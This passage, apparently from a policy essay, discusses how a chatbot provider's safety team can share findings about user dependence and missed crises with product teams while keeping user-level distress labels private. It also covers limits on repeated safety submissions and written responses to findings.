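To find out whether distress labels affect notifications, an assessor could run the test described earlier, in which only the label changes. The public report could give the number of systems tested and the number that failed, without revealing trade secrets.

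### Sharing findings but not labels

Strict separation between safety and product teams could hurt the users it is meant to protect. If the safety team discovers that a warmer chatbot makes vulnerable users more dependent, the product team has to change the chatbot. An engineer who knows only that version B "failed a safety review" may fix the wrong thing while users continue to suffer. OpenAI took months to add break reminders even though its safety researchers could speak to the product team directly, and separating them might have lengthened the delay.

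Most of these fixes don't require a list of distressed users, however. The provider could divide the information like this:

| The product team receives | The safety team keeps |
| --- | --- |
| Version B increased signs of dependence in long chats | Which users showed those signs |
| Invented chats that reproduce the bad answers | The original conversations |
| The number of missed crises for each model version | The distress scores behind the total |
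| A set of test conversations to run before each release | Live labels |

This would give the engineers enough to find and fix most faults. When they can't reproduce a fault with invented chats, the safety team could show the real conversation to one named engineer for a few days and log the access.

Even sharing totals requires care. If the safety team reported how often flagged users returned under each version, the growth team could choose the one they returned to most often. Reporting signs of dependence instead would help the growth team much less with retention.

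The provider should also limit how many versions a team may submit for testing. Suppose the safety team's test wrongly clears a harmful version 5% of the time. If the growth team submits 20 equally harmful versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because product teams normally test many small variations.

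The product team should have to answer each serious finding in writing within a fixed time, say 30 days, and explain any decision not to make a change. Otherwise the safety team could share everything it learned and the product team could still release the same version to users.
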